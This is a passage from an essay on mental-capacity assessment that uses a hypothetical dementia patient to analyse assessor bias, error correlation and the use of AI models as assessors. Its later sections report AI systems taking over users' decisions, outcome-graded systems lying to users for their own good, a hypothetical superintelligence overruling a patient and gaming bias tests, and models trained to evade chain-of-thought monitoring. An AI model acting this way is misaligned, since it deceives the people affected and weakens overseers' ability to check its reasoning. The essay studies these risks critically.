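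More structured assessment seems to reduce bias somewhat. According to Palo Alto University, the supposed employer had less effect on the risk scale, which leaves less to the expert's judgement than the psychopathy scale. The university also summarises a later study in *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, whose title suggests that experts can more easily favour their side when the evidence is weak. Evidence about capacity is often weak too, because half an hour with a tired patient leaves the assessor a lot to interpret.

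Grisso and Appelbaum, who drew up the American list of four abilities, developed a structured capacity interview in which the assessor takes every patient through the facts of her own illness and treatment and rates her answers. This makes it harder for an assessor to skew the questions, for example by asking six about falls and one about home. But the interview has no pass mark, so the assessor still decides how much ability is enough.

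Disclosing an interest does not remove the bias either. The experts in the experiment knew which side they were supposedly on, as everyone in a courtroom would, and their scores still shifted. A judge who knew the average shift could subtract three points from every prosecution expert's score, but that would correct too little for the most biased experts and penalise the fair ones.

Disclosure is still useful. The consultant could write on the form that he opposes Mrs Pryce's plan and would lead the decision if she were found to lack capacity. Her family or lawyer would then know which of his conclusions to question first.

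### How often assessors agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between assessors with a statistic called kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If two assessors agree on a proportion *P* of patients, and chance would make them agree on a proportion *E*, then

kappa = (*P* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

Kappa measures agreement between assessors beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. If two assessors each find that 80 per cent of patients have capacity, they would agree on 68 per cent of patients by chance. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

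Agreement between capacity assessors varies widely across studies. Practising psychiatrists' answers on two written cases agreed poorly with an expert's (kappa 0.17 and 0.12). Senior American doctors with expertise in old age also showed limited agreement about patients with mild Alzheimer's disease. But doctors' and nurses' assessments agreed more closely in another comparison (kappa 0.72), and two research interviewers who saw the same psychiatric inpatients up to a week apart agreed almost perfectly.

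Part of the difference must come from the patients. Obvious cases raise the figures, as they did in Lausanne, while mild dementia produces many borderline cases. Unlike ordinary psychiatrists, the research interviewers also worked on the same project and shared a method.

For Mrs Pryce, the low figures mean that the result may depend on who assesses her. High agreement would not necessarily protect her, because two assessors can agree and both be wrong. If two assessors each misjudge 10 per cent of patients, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree about 82 per cent of the time. If they misjudge the same patients in the same way, they will agree every time. A hospital that stopped using second assessors who often disagreed with the first could therefore end up keeping those who make the same mistakes as the first.

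### The arithmetic of a second opinion

In the American survey on assisted suicide, most forensic psychiatrists wanted at least two independent examiners. A second examiner adds less when both tend to make the same errors.

Suppose each of two assessors wrongly finds that 10 per cent of patients with capacity lack it, and the hospital treats a patient as incapable only if both assessors say so. If their errors are independent, both will misjudge 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of these patients. If they always misjudge the same patients, both will misjudge 10 per cent, and the second opinion will not have prevented any errors.

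For cases in between, let *q* be each assessor's error rate and *c* the correlation of their errors. By the definition of correlation,

*c* = (joint error rate − *q*²) / (*q*(1 − *q*))

Rearranging this gives a joint rate of *q*² + *cq*(1 − *q*), which for *q* = 0.1 is 0.01 + 0.09*c*.

Requiring agreement also makes it easier to miss incapacity, because one assessor's mistake is enough for a patient who lacks capacity to be judged to have it. If each assessor misses 10 per cent of the patients who lack capacity, and their errors have the same correlation *c*, together they miss a proportion of 0.19 − 0.09*c*.

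| Correlation of errors | False findings per 1,000 patients with capacity | Missed incapacities per 1,000 patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor only | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 10 | 190 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 163 |
| 0.7 | 73 | 127 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

Every row adds up to 200. With equal numbers of capable and incapable patients, requiring two assessors to agree replaces some false findings of incapacity with the same number of missed incapacities, so the total number of mistakes doesn't change.

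The exchange is more favourable when most of the people assessed have capacity. In the invented hospital with 1,000 patients, of whom 260 lack capacity, a single assessor who tested everyone would make 100 mistakes. Two assessors would make about 57 if their errors were unrelated, but about 87 if their errors had a correlation of 0.7. The exchange can also be worthwhile when taking a decision from a capable person is the worse error. This is arguably the case when she wants to go home and a care home place will still be available next month. The exchange is harder to defend when a confused patient is refusing treatment for meningitis.

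A third assessor who settles disagreements can reduce both kinds of mistake. If the three assessors' errors are unrelated, both error rates fall from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent, and the hospital needs the third assessor for only 18 per cent of patients. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, both rates fall to about 7.8 per cent, assuming that the shared errors affect all three assessors.

Nobody has a reliable figure for *c* on an ordinary ward, since measuring it requires knowing which findings were wrong. It is probably well above zero, because two assessors may have the same training, hear the same worried daughter, read the same note about "poor insight" and see Mrs Pryce on the same bad morning. In the bungalow case, the judge rejected the professionals' unanimous view that the woman lacked capacity. Treating their opinions as independent would have made the evidence that she lacked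 capacity look much stronger than it was.

A hospital can lower the correlation without knowing its size. The second assessor could see Mrs Pryce on another day, before reading the consultant's conclusion, and record an answer before they talk. It would help if the second assessor came from another profession, especially an occupational therapist who has watched many people manage at home. The second assessor will need some of the same facts, such as that the gas was left on, but can get them from whoever found it on rather than from the consultant's summary.

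### How often courts and boards overturn findings

Judges sometimes prefer an outsider's evidence to that of the clinician who knows the patient. In *Re C*, decided in the 1990s, a man with schizophrenia refused to let surgeons amputate his leg. The psychiatrist who had treated him for almost 18 months had gained his trust. But the judge preferred the evidence of psychiatrists the lawyers had brought in, and found that the man had capacity.

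Courts can also make things worse by taking away a right to decide that the first assessor had protected. In 1996 an English judge had to rule with extreme urgency on a woman who was refusing a caesarean section. Her consultant obstetrician thought that she had capacity, but the judge disregarded that view and found, with no supporting evidence, that she lacked it.

The proportion of findings that a court or board overturns is, on its own, a poor measure of how well it works. A board would reverse 5 per cent of findings if 5 per cent were wrong and it corrected them all, or if half were wrong and it corrected only a tenth of those. Michigan's low refusal rate for guardianships is ambiguous for the same reason.

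The cases that reach a court are also unusual, because somebody has to object, understand that a challenge is possible and keep going. This is easier with a lawyer or a determined relative. The reversal rate among these cases, whether high or low, therefore cannot be assumed to apply to findings that nobody challenged.

Independent assessors could estimate the error rate more fairly by re-examining a random sample of recent findings, including undisputed ones. The sample should include findings that a person had capacity, or it would miss people wrongly found to have it. The assessors would need to work quickly, because a patient's capacity may change within days. They could also make the same mistakes as the original assessors, so the estimate would still be uncertain.

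### The cost of waiting

Review takes time, and some patients have very little. More than four years passed between the Board's decision about Starson and the Supreme Court's ruling. Sudiksha Thirumalesh died before the Court of Appeal overturned the finding that she lacked capacity. Even the 21 days the law allows for deprivation of liberty assessments would be too long for a patient who wants to spend her last fortnight at home.

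Who suffers from the delay depends on whether the finding takes effect before it is reviewed. If the consultant's finding takes effect at once, Mrs Pryce waits in the care home, and the delay harms her if he was wrong. If it takes effect only after a review, she waits at home, but a woman in her place who couldn't understand the danger might be badly hurt. In Ontario, a treatment generally cannot begin while the patient is challenging the finding, except in an emergency. In England, section 5 lets a clinician act on a reasonable belief, although serious disputes should go to court.

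A sensible rule would depend on which steps can be undone. Doctors should treat meningitis now and hold the review afterwards, because a patient who dies cannot benefit from a decision in their favour. Moving Mrs Pryce into a care home for a month is easier to reverse, as long as nobody sells her house or clears out her kitchen before an independent assessor has seen her.

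## How today's AI systems perform as judges of people and of one another

An AI system will never have to attend an inquest into Mrs Pryce's death, and it doesn't need to free up her bed. A hospital could also give it her case before the consultant had shared his opinion. These are attractive qualities in a second assessor, but the hospital would still need to know how well the system judges capacity, and whether another AI system would catch its mistakes or repeat them.

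Most of the relevant research concerns large language models, which are programs, such as ChatGPT, that learn from large amounts of text to produce answers in ordinary language. Few studies examine them as judges of mental capacity, and only one seems to have tested them directly on real cases.

### Three models and 234 Turkish cases

*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the files of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had sent to one hospital between 2018 and 2024. A board of three specialists had examined each person and recommended some form of guardianship or none. The researchers turned each file into a short anonymous description without the board's conclusion. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they gave the models these descriptions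 and the relevant articles of the Turkish Civil Code.

The table shows how often each model agreed with the board. The counts follow from the percentages that Aydogan and colleagues report.

| Board's recommendation | Cases | ChatGPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full guardianship because of mental disorder | 154 | 150 | 147 | 143 |
| Guardianship at the person's own request, because of age or illness | 27 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
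| A legal adviser for certain transactions | 18 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| No guardianship | 34 | 31 | 32 | 33 |
| All cases, including one of addiction or mismanagement | 234 | 193 (82.5%) | 202 (86.3%) | 186 (79.5%) |

The totals are less impressive than they look, because a rule that recommended full guardianship for everybody would have agreed with the board 66 per cent of the time. For the 45 people in the two middle rows, ChatGPT agreed with the board on 11, Gemini on 22 and Claude on 9. Similarly, the doctors in Lausanne had excellent overall accuracy that came largely from clear-cut cases.

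The models did worst in cases where guardianship depends on the person's own request, and they usually recommended full guardianship instead. This was partly because the court files didn't reliably record whether the person had made such a request, so the descriptions left it out. Aydogan and colleagues think the models also gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities people still had.

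The descriptions did not include the person's request, so the study cannot show whether the models judge people more harshly for disagreeing with a recommendation. The descriptions also included some conclusions that others had already drawn. The sample case describes a 72-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease whose psychiatric examination found "impaired insight and judgment". Mrs Pryce's file in this form would give a model the consultant's verdict on her insight and might leave out that she had only said that everybody falls.

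The comparison is also limited because the board's recommendations may have been wrong. If the board was too ready to find incapacity in people with dementia, a model with the same fault would score well. When the researchers repeated all the cases about a month later, the models gave the same answer for 94 to 97 per cent of them, but this is little evidence that the answers were right, because a model can make the same mistake consistently.

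### Models that agree with each other and not with doctors

Three older models often disagreed with doctors but agreed with one another. For *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) wrote 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy, 13 of them on capacity to consent or refusal of treatment. In one, a 79-year-old man with a history of heart attacks has chest pain and refuses help from an ambulance crew. He is distressed but knows who he is, where he is and what day it is. The question is whether the crew should take him to hospital.

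The researchers gave the cases to ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.1 and Gemini 1.5, and separately to five doctors. The doctors agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.77, and the models agreed with one another at 0.73. But when compared with the doctors' majority view, ChatGPT scored 0.32, LLaMA 0.14 and Gemini 0. Gemini matched the doctors on 22 of the 44 cases, the number expected from random guessing between two answers.

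If the doctors were right, a hospital that trusted the three models because they agreed would have been badly misled. The doctors may have been wrong, since there were only five of them, from emergency medicine, surgery and radiology. In either case, the members of the group that was wrong mostly made the same mistakes.

Mugu and colleagues then reworded their instructions and questions until the results stopped improving, and the models matched the doctors on 38 to 40 cases. They measured the improvement on the same cases they had used to find the better wording, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Some of the rewording also hinted at the answer. Gemini first said that a surgeon could operate on a nine-year-old's broken elbow, but changed its answer after the new question asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority". The consultant's phone call to his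 friend would work in much the same way, so the person who would decide in the patient's place should not write the model's instructions.

Clinicians and models can also be inconsistent in the same way. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven language models. Each rated how well patients with neurodevelopmental disorders, such as autism, could function, and decided whether the patients should be eligible for support. Among both clinicians and models, the ratings had no significant association with the decisions, though the groups were small and the study could have missed a weak link. The models also rated themselves as more intellectually humble than the clinicians did, averaging 41 points against 29, but their humility scores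 were unrelated to how consistent they were.

### What a model can learn from an interview

A more direct test would have a model score capacity interviews that human experts have already scored. There is plenty of suitable material. *Measures of healthcare decision-making ability in cognitive aging*, a 2025 review, found that Grisso and Appelbaum's structured interview was the most common measure, used in 22 articles. The interview takes a trained examiner 15 to 20 minutes.

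The nearest result comes from *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025), in which a language model read transcripts of interviews with people at high risk of schizophrenia and scored their symptoms on a standard psychiatric scale. Its scores agreed with the human ones about as well as human raters agree with each other. This is encouraging for the routine parts of a capacity assessment, such as checking whether Mrs Pryce repeated the risks correctly. It is weaker evidence about the harder parts, where an assessor must decide what her answers show about her ability to weigh those risks, and how much ability is enough.

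The same researchers suspected that transcripts mainly cover what the interviewer asked about and leave out mannerisms and movements. If the consultant asks six questions about falls and one about home, the model gets six answers about falls and one about home. An outside model that reads only his interview is therefore less independent of him than it seems.

A long conversation also doesn't necessarily reveal how someone makes decisions. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), researchers interviewed 46 people and had models predict 25 of each person's decisions. No part of the interview gave reliably better predictions than the study's two baselines. Tailored follow-up questions helped the models infer people's personalities but not predict their decisions. A model might correctly conclude that Mrs Pryce is cautious and still have little basis for saying that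 going home is out of character for her.

Models may be better at explaining a decision than at judging someone's ability to make it. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial of patients who needed an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Those who could ask GPT-3 questions understood the risks better than those who had only a doctor's explanation. Patients with dementia might gain less from this, but a model that can explain things patiently at any hour could be part of the help that English law requires.

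### How much of their error models share

Researchers have come closer to measuring *c*, the correlation between two assessors' errors, in language models than on hospital wards, because they can give hundreds of models the same questions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one public set of tests, this happened 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. Across 349 models on another set, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

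Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when different companies built them. This matters because a hospital would want the two most accurate models it could get.

The 60 per cent figure cannot be used directly in the second-opinion formula, because a capacity assessment has only one possible wrong answer, and two assessors who are both wrong about Mrs Pryce must therefore agree. The relevant figure is how often the two assessors are wrong about the same people.

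In another test, which comes closer to this, the researchers asked 20 models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI to rate how well job applicants' résumés fitted various jobs, and compared the ratings with a person's. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the two models' deviations from the person's ratings had a correlation of about 0.65.

Suppose two AI assessors had that correlation, and each wrongly found that 10 per cent of people with capacity lacked it. Of 1,000 people with capacity, each assessor would misjudge 100, and both would misjudge about 69. If a finding of incapacity required both to agree, the second assessor would prevent about a third of the false findings, whereas an independent one would prevent nine tenths.

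The 0.65 is only a rough guide because it comes from rating résumés on a scale, which is quite different from making a yes-or-no finding about whether someone understands a risk. It may also be too high, because Kim and colleagues had to treat the human rating as correct. If the human rater misjudged a résumé and both models rated it correctly, the calculation would count this as a shared error.

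Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of shared mistakes that adjusts for the agreement two accurate models would reach by chance. On yes-or-no questions, the measure equals *c* if both models simply give an answer and have the same error rate. They applied it to 130 models on difficult multiple-choice tests, comparing each model with others of similar ability from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a different internal design did not seem to eliminate it.

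Both studies date from the first half of 2025, so neither covers the models a hospital could buy in late 2026. They also use exam questions with known answers, and models' errors in judging capacity might overlap more or less than their errors on those questions. But the trend matters for anyone who expects better models to give better second opinions.

In a hypothetical case, two fairly weak models each make false findings 10 per cent of the time, with an error correlation of 0.3. Two better models each do so 5 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.7.

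| | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
|---|---|---|
| False findings by one model, per 1,000 people with capacity | 100 | 50 |
| False findings by both models | 37 | 36 |
| Prevented by the second model | 63 | 14 |

People with capacity are hardly any safer with the stronger pair, but people who lack capacity benefit. If the same rates apply to them, missed incapacities fall from 163 to 64 per 1,000. The stronger models are therefore the better purchase. But the hospital may mistake their agreement for a thorough check, when the second model catches far less than the second model in the weaker pair did.

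### Whether models favour answers like their own

Developers often use one model to mark another's work. Goel and colleagues found that when a model marks its own answers too generously, switching to a different marker may not be enough to fix the problem. They had nine models mark, without an answer key, 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions. The markers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this was deserved, because more accurate models also earned better marks, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

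In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from its own family, as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, a model from another company. On a multiple-choice version of the test, which needed no marker, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model scored 51 per cent.

Kim and colleagues explain that a model will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same wrong answer itself, which doesn't require anything like loyalty. Similarly, a psychiatrist who had never met the consultant could approve his reasoning about Mrs Pryce because they would have reasoned as he did.

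An AI grader can seem to favour its own replies when it is lenient towards all replies. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 to grade 20 models' replies in mental health conversations. After correcting for Gemini's general leniency and the other two graders' strictness, it found that none of the three showed a preference for its own replies beyond random noise. Before this correction, each grader seemed to score its own replies quite differently from others, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

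A hospital could make the same correction for an AI assessor's general strictness by running it on thousands of cases, whereas a psychiatrist may see only a few dozen a year. This would not correct mistakes that all the graders share. The three graders in *HealthBench-Psych* ranked the 20 models in almost the same order, which might mean that they were all correct or that they all made the same mistakes.

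Kim and colleagues recommend checking each AI judge against questions with known answers, separately for each model it judges. Capacity assessments have no known answers, so a hospital would have to use the findings of several careful human assessors who had worked independently. Any mistakes those assessors shared would become part of the standard.

### How models treat people's choices

An AI assessor might also repeat the human bias and rate Mrs Pryce's abilities lower because she rejects its advice. Research on how models respond to users' choices gives reason to worry about two opposite faults.

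AI systems sometimes take over decisions that belong to the user. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a pattern in real conversations in which an AI system told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, drugs, dating and careers. Some of these conversations ran to more than 200 exchanges. The system made definite value judgements without asking users what risks they found acceptable. Users kept asking for permission and often adopted the system's standards as their own. They kept their legal right to decide, but a person who asks whether she is allowed to go home has partly given up the decision.

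The other fault is going along with whatever the user seems to want. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) argues that a model's answers to personal questions can reinforce the user's leanings. It adds that models rarely ask clarifying questions, so they tend to fill in missing details and answer confidently. This might lead too easily to a finding of capacity if Mrs Pryce is the user, but the same tendency would work against her if the user is a consultant who types that his patient has poor insight and wants an unsafe discharge.

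Users' approval is a poor guide to which answers respect their autonomy. *LLMs as Oracles* cites a large analysis in which people sometimes gave higher ratings to exchanges that reduced their control, such as having a model write an emotionally important message word for word. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) argues that developers tend to treat safety and autonomy as a choice between refusing and complying, and leave the responses in between largely undefined. For Mrs Pryce, those responses include explaining the danger again and asking what she would do after a fall.

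The values a model puts first can also depend on who is making the decision. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested which ethical values models prioritised in medical dilemmas and found that the decision-maker mattered more than any other feature of the context. OpenAI's GPT models were more likely to favour autonomy, and also the patient's benefit, when an individual or a medical team was deciding than when a committee was. So telling a model that the consultant will make the best interests decision might change its finding on Mrs Pryce's capacity, even though who decides has no bearing on her abilities.

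None of these results shows how a model judges a patient's capacity after she refuses its advice. A hospital could test this fairly cheaply by giving a model a recorded interview, asking it for a recommendation, and then having it judge the patient's capacity in two versions, one where she accepts the recommendation and one where she refuses it. The hospital can start the model afresh for each version, whereas a psychiatrist would remember the first when judging the second.

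Some findings would change at random, as 3 to 6 per cent did when Aydogan and colleagues repeated identical cases. Random changes should be equally common in both directions. Suppose that in 1,000 interviews, 70 patients passed when they agreed and failed when they refused, while 20 did the reverse. The surplus of 50 would be a reasonable estimate of how many findings of incapacity resulted from the refusal itself. Some of the surplus might reflect a risk-sensitive standard, so the researchers should again include choices that are equally dangerous but not equally recommended.

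### Whether people can check the result

Hospitals would probably ask a clinician to review an AI assessor's conclusions. Aydogan and colleagues recommend this and say that such systems should never decide alone, but their results suggest that this review would be harder than it sounds.

Specialists rated 84 per cent of the models' written explanations as adequate. They flagged only 4 of 702 answers for recommending full guardianship without clear justification or not properly considering milder options. Yet 121 of the 702 differed from the board's decision, and many of those recommended full guardianship when the board had thought the person needed something less. The specialists were checking the quality of the reasons, so they weren't supposed to catch every disagreement, but an explanation can evidently pass review and still support the wrong result.

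In a smaller part of the study, two specialists reviewed 60 cases first without AI help and later with it. They revised their initial recommendations in 13.3 per cent of the unassisted reviews and 6.7 per cent of the assisted ones. The AI may have helped them get more cases right at the first attempt. They may also have stopped looking for problems after reading a fluent answer, or become quicker with practice.

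AI systems can be more persuasive than people who argue professionally or competitively. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. In written conversations, they moved people's attitudes by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group, and the AI moved attitudes 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

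The people in those conversations weren't trained reviewers, and a psychiatrist who has met Mrs Pryce knows things they didn't. Still, an overworked clinician may find it hard to say what is wrong with a well-argued case for incapacity, and Mrs Pryce would find it harder. A hospital could reduce the problem by having the clinician record a finding before seeing the model's, as it might with two human assessors.

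Reviewers could also look at how the model reached its answer. Many models first write out their working, called a chain of thought, which people or other programs can check for signs of trouble. That check may be getting weaker. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's September 2026 model card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well such monitoring works compared with previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

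According to OpenAI's safety overview of Astra from the same month, the findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and found it less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. So the results don't show that Astra's written reasons would be false in an ordinary capacity assessment.

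They do make it less safe to assume that the reasons a model gives are complete. Suppose a model writes that Mrs Pryce lacks capacity because she got the day of her fall wrong and ignored the risk from the gas. Even if her lawyer answered both points, the finding might still depend on her age or her refusal of the care home, which the model never mentioned. The consultant's notes can be incomplete in the same way, but her lawyer could at least have the model repeat the assessment with her age changed, or with her agreeing to the care home, and see whether the answer changes.

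## Independent assessment if only superintelligent systems can perform it

Mrs Pryce's lawyer can challenge today's models because he understands what they are judging. He knows the dangers of gas and falls, so he can tell a sensible reason from a strange one. A superintelligent system, a hypothetical AI far more able than any human at nearly every intellectual task, might assess her understanding of things he could never follow.

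No such system exists yet. The hypothesis to test has three parts:

- Some choices have consequences that only superintelligent systems can understand.
- Only those systems can therefore tell whether a person has understood the consequences.
- The same systems run the care that follows a finding of incapacity, so the assessor is also the would-be decider.

Suppose one superintelligent system runs the ward, the carers' rota and the local care homes. It predicts that Mrs Pryce has a 70 per cent chance of dying by spring if she goes home, and a 20 per cent chance in a care home. The prediction depends on thousands of small interactions between her medicines, her sleep, her way of walking and her house, and no doctor can follow it. She says she accepts the risk and wants to go home. The system finds that she lacks capacity because she does not understand why going home is so dangerous, and prepares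 to choose a care home for her.

### How much she has to understand

Mrs Pryce would not have to follow all this under English law. In its note on the bungalow case, 39 Essex Chambers says that a person need only understand and weigh the salient details of a decision, and that different people may give those details different weight. The salient detail here is that she will probably die by spring if she goes home. She can understand that without knowing why, much as patients agree to a general anaesthetic although doctors don't fully know how it works.

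Even if only the system understands the danger, a human can check whether she understands enough to decide. The consultant can ask her what the system predicts, whether she thinks it applies to her, and why she still wants to go.

Perhaps no summary would be adequate, because the details matter and no human mind can hold them. In that case, the consultant, the lawyer and every judge would fail the test too. Under the Mental Capacity Act, her inability would not count as incapacity, because everybody shares it and so her dementia is not the cause. The Act also limits the consequences she must understand to reasonably foreseeable ones, and it is unclear whether a consequence that only a machine can foresee would count.

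The hypothesis is more plausible when applied to the choice of what goes into the summary. Suppose the system tells Mrs Pryce about the 70 per cent but leaves out that changing one of her tablets would remove most of the danger. She could understand every word and still be misled, and perhaps only another superintelligent system would notice the omission. This problem is serious, but it concerns the honesty of the explanation more than her ability to understand it.

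### Whether better measurement gives a right to decide

Suppose the system measures Mrs Pryce's ability perfectly and puts it at 0.6. It must still judge whether 0.6 is enough, which depends partly on how much protection people ought to have. There is also some doubt about what it should measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that tests of capacity are multiplying while people still disagree about whether the tests track what is important.

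A very accurate assessor could also make the same mistake as a human one. The judge in the bungalow case warned that professionals may decide that a person *should* care more about the physical security of a care home and less about the emotional security of her own home. A system could predict exactly how much safer Mrs Pryce would be in the care home and still be no better able than the consultant to judge how much her kitchen should matter to her.

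Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines whether greater ability would give a superintelligent system authority over people. He draws on the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to assume that knowing more gives someone the right to rule. Rost is writing about governments, but his argument seems to extend to Mrs Pryce's discharge. A dietitian's greater knowledge of food, for example, doesn't give them the right to decide what she eats.

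The most promising defence of the system's authority that Rost considers comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. On Raz's view, an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. They do not need to understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record, which is roughly how most people trust a pharmacist.

Rost doubts that this would work for a system far more able than its overseers. It could influence the measures people use to judge it, and it would change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened otherwise. Both worries apply to Mrs Pryce's case. If the system moves her and writes the care home's records, those records may show that she is safe and well, but nobody could tell from them how she would have managed at home.

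A court can use a machine's measurement without letting the machine decide the case. Rost cites *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a computer program's estimate of an offender's risk in sentencing, but not to let the program determine the sentence. English judges treat human experts similarly. A judgment quoted on the legal blog Suesspicious Minds says the court must consider all the evidence, not merely the independent expert's views. Rost points out that this distinction depends on judges being able to reach their own view, which is harder when the expert is vastly more able than they are.

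In *Living with artificial intelligence*, Price and Vold suggest that if we give machines general intelligence, safety seems to require giving them moral authority too. That may be right about a machine's own conduct, since we would want it to refuse to do terrible things. But it doesn't obviously extend to deciding where Mrs Pryce should live. A hospital chaplain may reason about morality better than she does, yet nobody thinks he should make that decision for her.

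Parliament could try to settle the value question itself by telling the system how much ability is enough. But Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligent AI would be hard to instruct sensibly, even if it were willing to obey. An instruction such as "find incapacity only if she misses something that matters" leaves the system to decide what matters.

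The premise therefore describes capacity law poorly. It is still worth granting, because a future law might require more understanding than the present one, and hospitals might get used to relying on the system.

### What a system could gain

A superintelligent system might not share the consultant's fear of an inquest or need for the bed, but it could have other motives. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026), a legal article about AI companions, warns that if superintelligent systems could build up wealth and use it independently, their interests might not align with human welfare. A system that earned fees from care homes would have a financial interest, as did the nursing homes that sought guardianship over people who owed them money.

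Even a system that owned nothing could have a stake in the assessment if its developers had trained it to keep patients alive, because a finding of incapacity could help it do so. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI systems should aim for, argues that a system graded only on outcomes would learn to deceive users for their own good, because the grading can't distinguish an honest answer from a beneficial lie. Such a system might tell Mrs Pryce that her chance of dying at home is 90 per cent when its own estimate is 70.

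The table shows how well five arrangements meet the five requirements of independence. Its judgements are based on analysis, since nobody has tried any of these arrangements with a superintelligent system.

| Arrangement | No stake | Not appointed by the would-be decider | Separate errors | Reasons she can contest | Power to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy of the same system | No | No | No | Only in summary | Yes, but it would rarely disagree |
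| System from another developer | Possible | Possible | Partly | Only in summary | Possible |
| System that argues only for her | Wants her to win | Yes, if she or a public body chooses it | Looks for the first system's errors | Yes, with its help | No |
| Human tribunal hearing two opposed systems | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the systems mislead it | Yes, at a hearing | Yes |
| Choice stands without assessment | No assessor | No assessor | No assessor | No finding to contest | Not needed |

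Every "yes" in the last column depends on the care system obeying. If it controls the carers, the front door and the taxi, Mrs Pryce may not get home even if a tribunal rules that she can go. The arrangements work better if people keep control of a few simple things, such as her keys and the money for her carers.

Rost also warns that safeguards which are separate today might fail together. A central bank can be secretive and still answer to politicians who can replace its leaders. Seeing a superintelligent system's reasons, questioning it and punishing it would all depend on overseers who could tell when it was wrong. But he considers only a single system, and accepts that several systems checking one another might do better.

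### A second copy or a rival's system

A second copy of the care system would be little help to Mrs Pryce. It would share the first copy's aims and most of its mistakes, so it would confirm nearly every wrong finding. It could catch random errors. The hospital could also test it for bias by showing it a version of the case in which she agrees to the care home, but a superintelligent system might recognise the test and adjust its answer.

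A system from another developer could have different aims, provided that its developer has no care homes and a public body chooses it. Its mistakes would still overlap with the first system's. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how much a panel gains from extra members. If every pair of members has the same correlation of errors *c*, then *K* members are worth about

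*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*c*)

independent ones. With the 0.65 that researchers found when models from different companies rated résumés, ten systems would be worth about one and a half independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than 1.54. The best three-model panel in *SLMJury* was right 89.61 per cent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single model.

Rival developers may also share an interest. If two companies each run care homes and assess each other's residents, both benefit if each is lenient with the other's findings, even if they never discuss it. A company that hoped to take over the contract might instead find fault with sound decisions. Among present models, the overlap in mistakes grew with ability, but nobody knows whether superintelligent systems' mistakes would overlap more or less than those of present ones.

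### A system that argues for her

Mrs Pryce could instead have an AI advocate whose only duty is to argue for her. It could spot that the care system had left out the tablet. It could work out a full package of support at home, which the council never did for the woman in the bungalow case. It could then explain the options to Mrs Pryce as often as she liked.

The advocate's developers would have to decide whether it argues for what she wants or for what is good for her. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper about designing AI to help people flourish, discusses when an AI system may resist a person's stated preferences for the sake of her longer-term good, and who has the standing to define that good, but offers no simple answer. The answer seems easier for an advocate, because the care system already argues for its idea of her good, and if the advocate also argued for what is good for her,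 nobody would argue for what she wants.

The advocate must also know what Mrs Pryce values. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) describes paternalism as unjustified when someone gives a person only the options he thinks are best for her and hasn't met the burden of justifying this. It adds that this can happen when people buy or design an AI product to help someone without understanding her goals. An advocate that won Mrs Pryce a beautiful flat with an alarm in every room might have misunderstood what she wanted.

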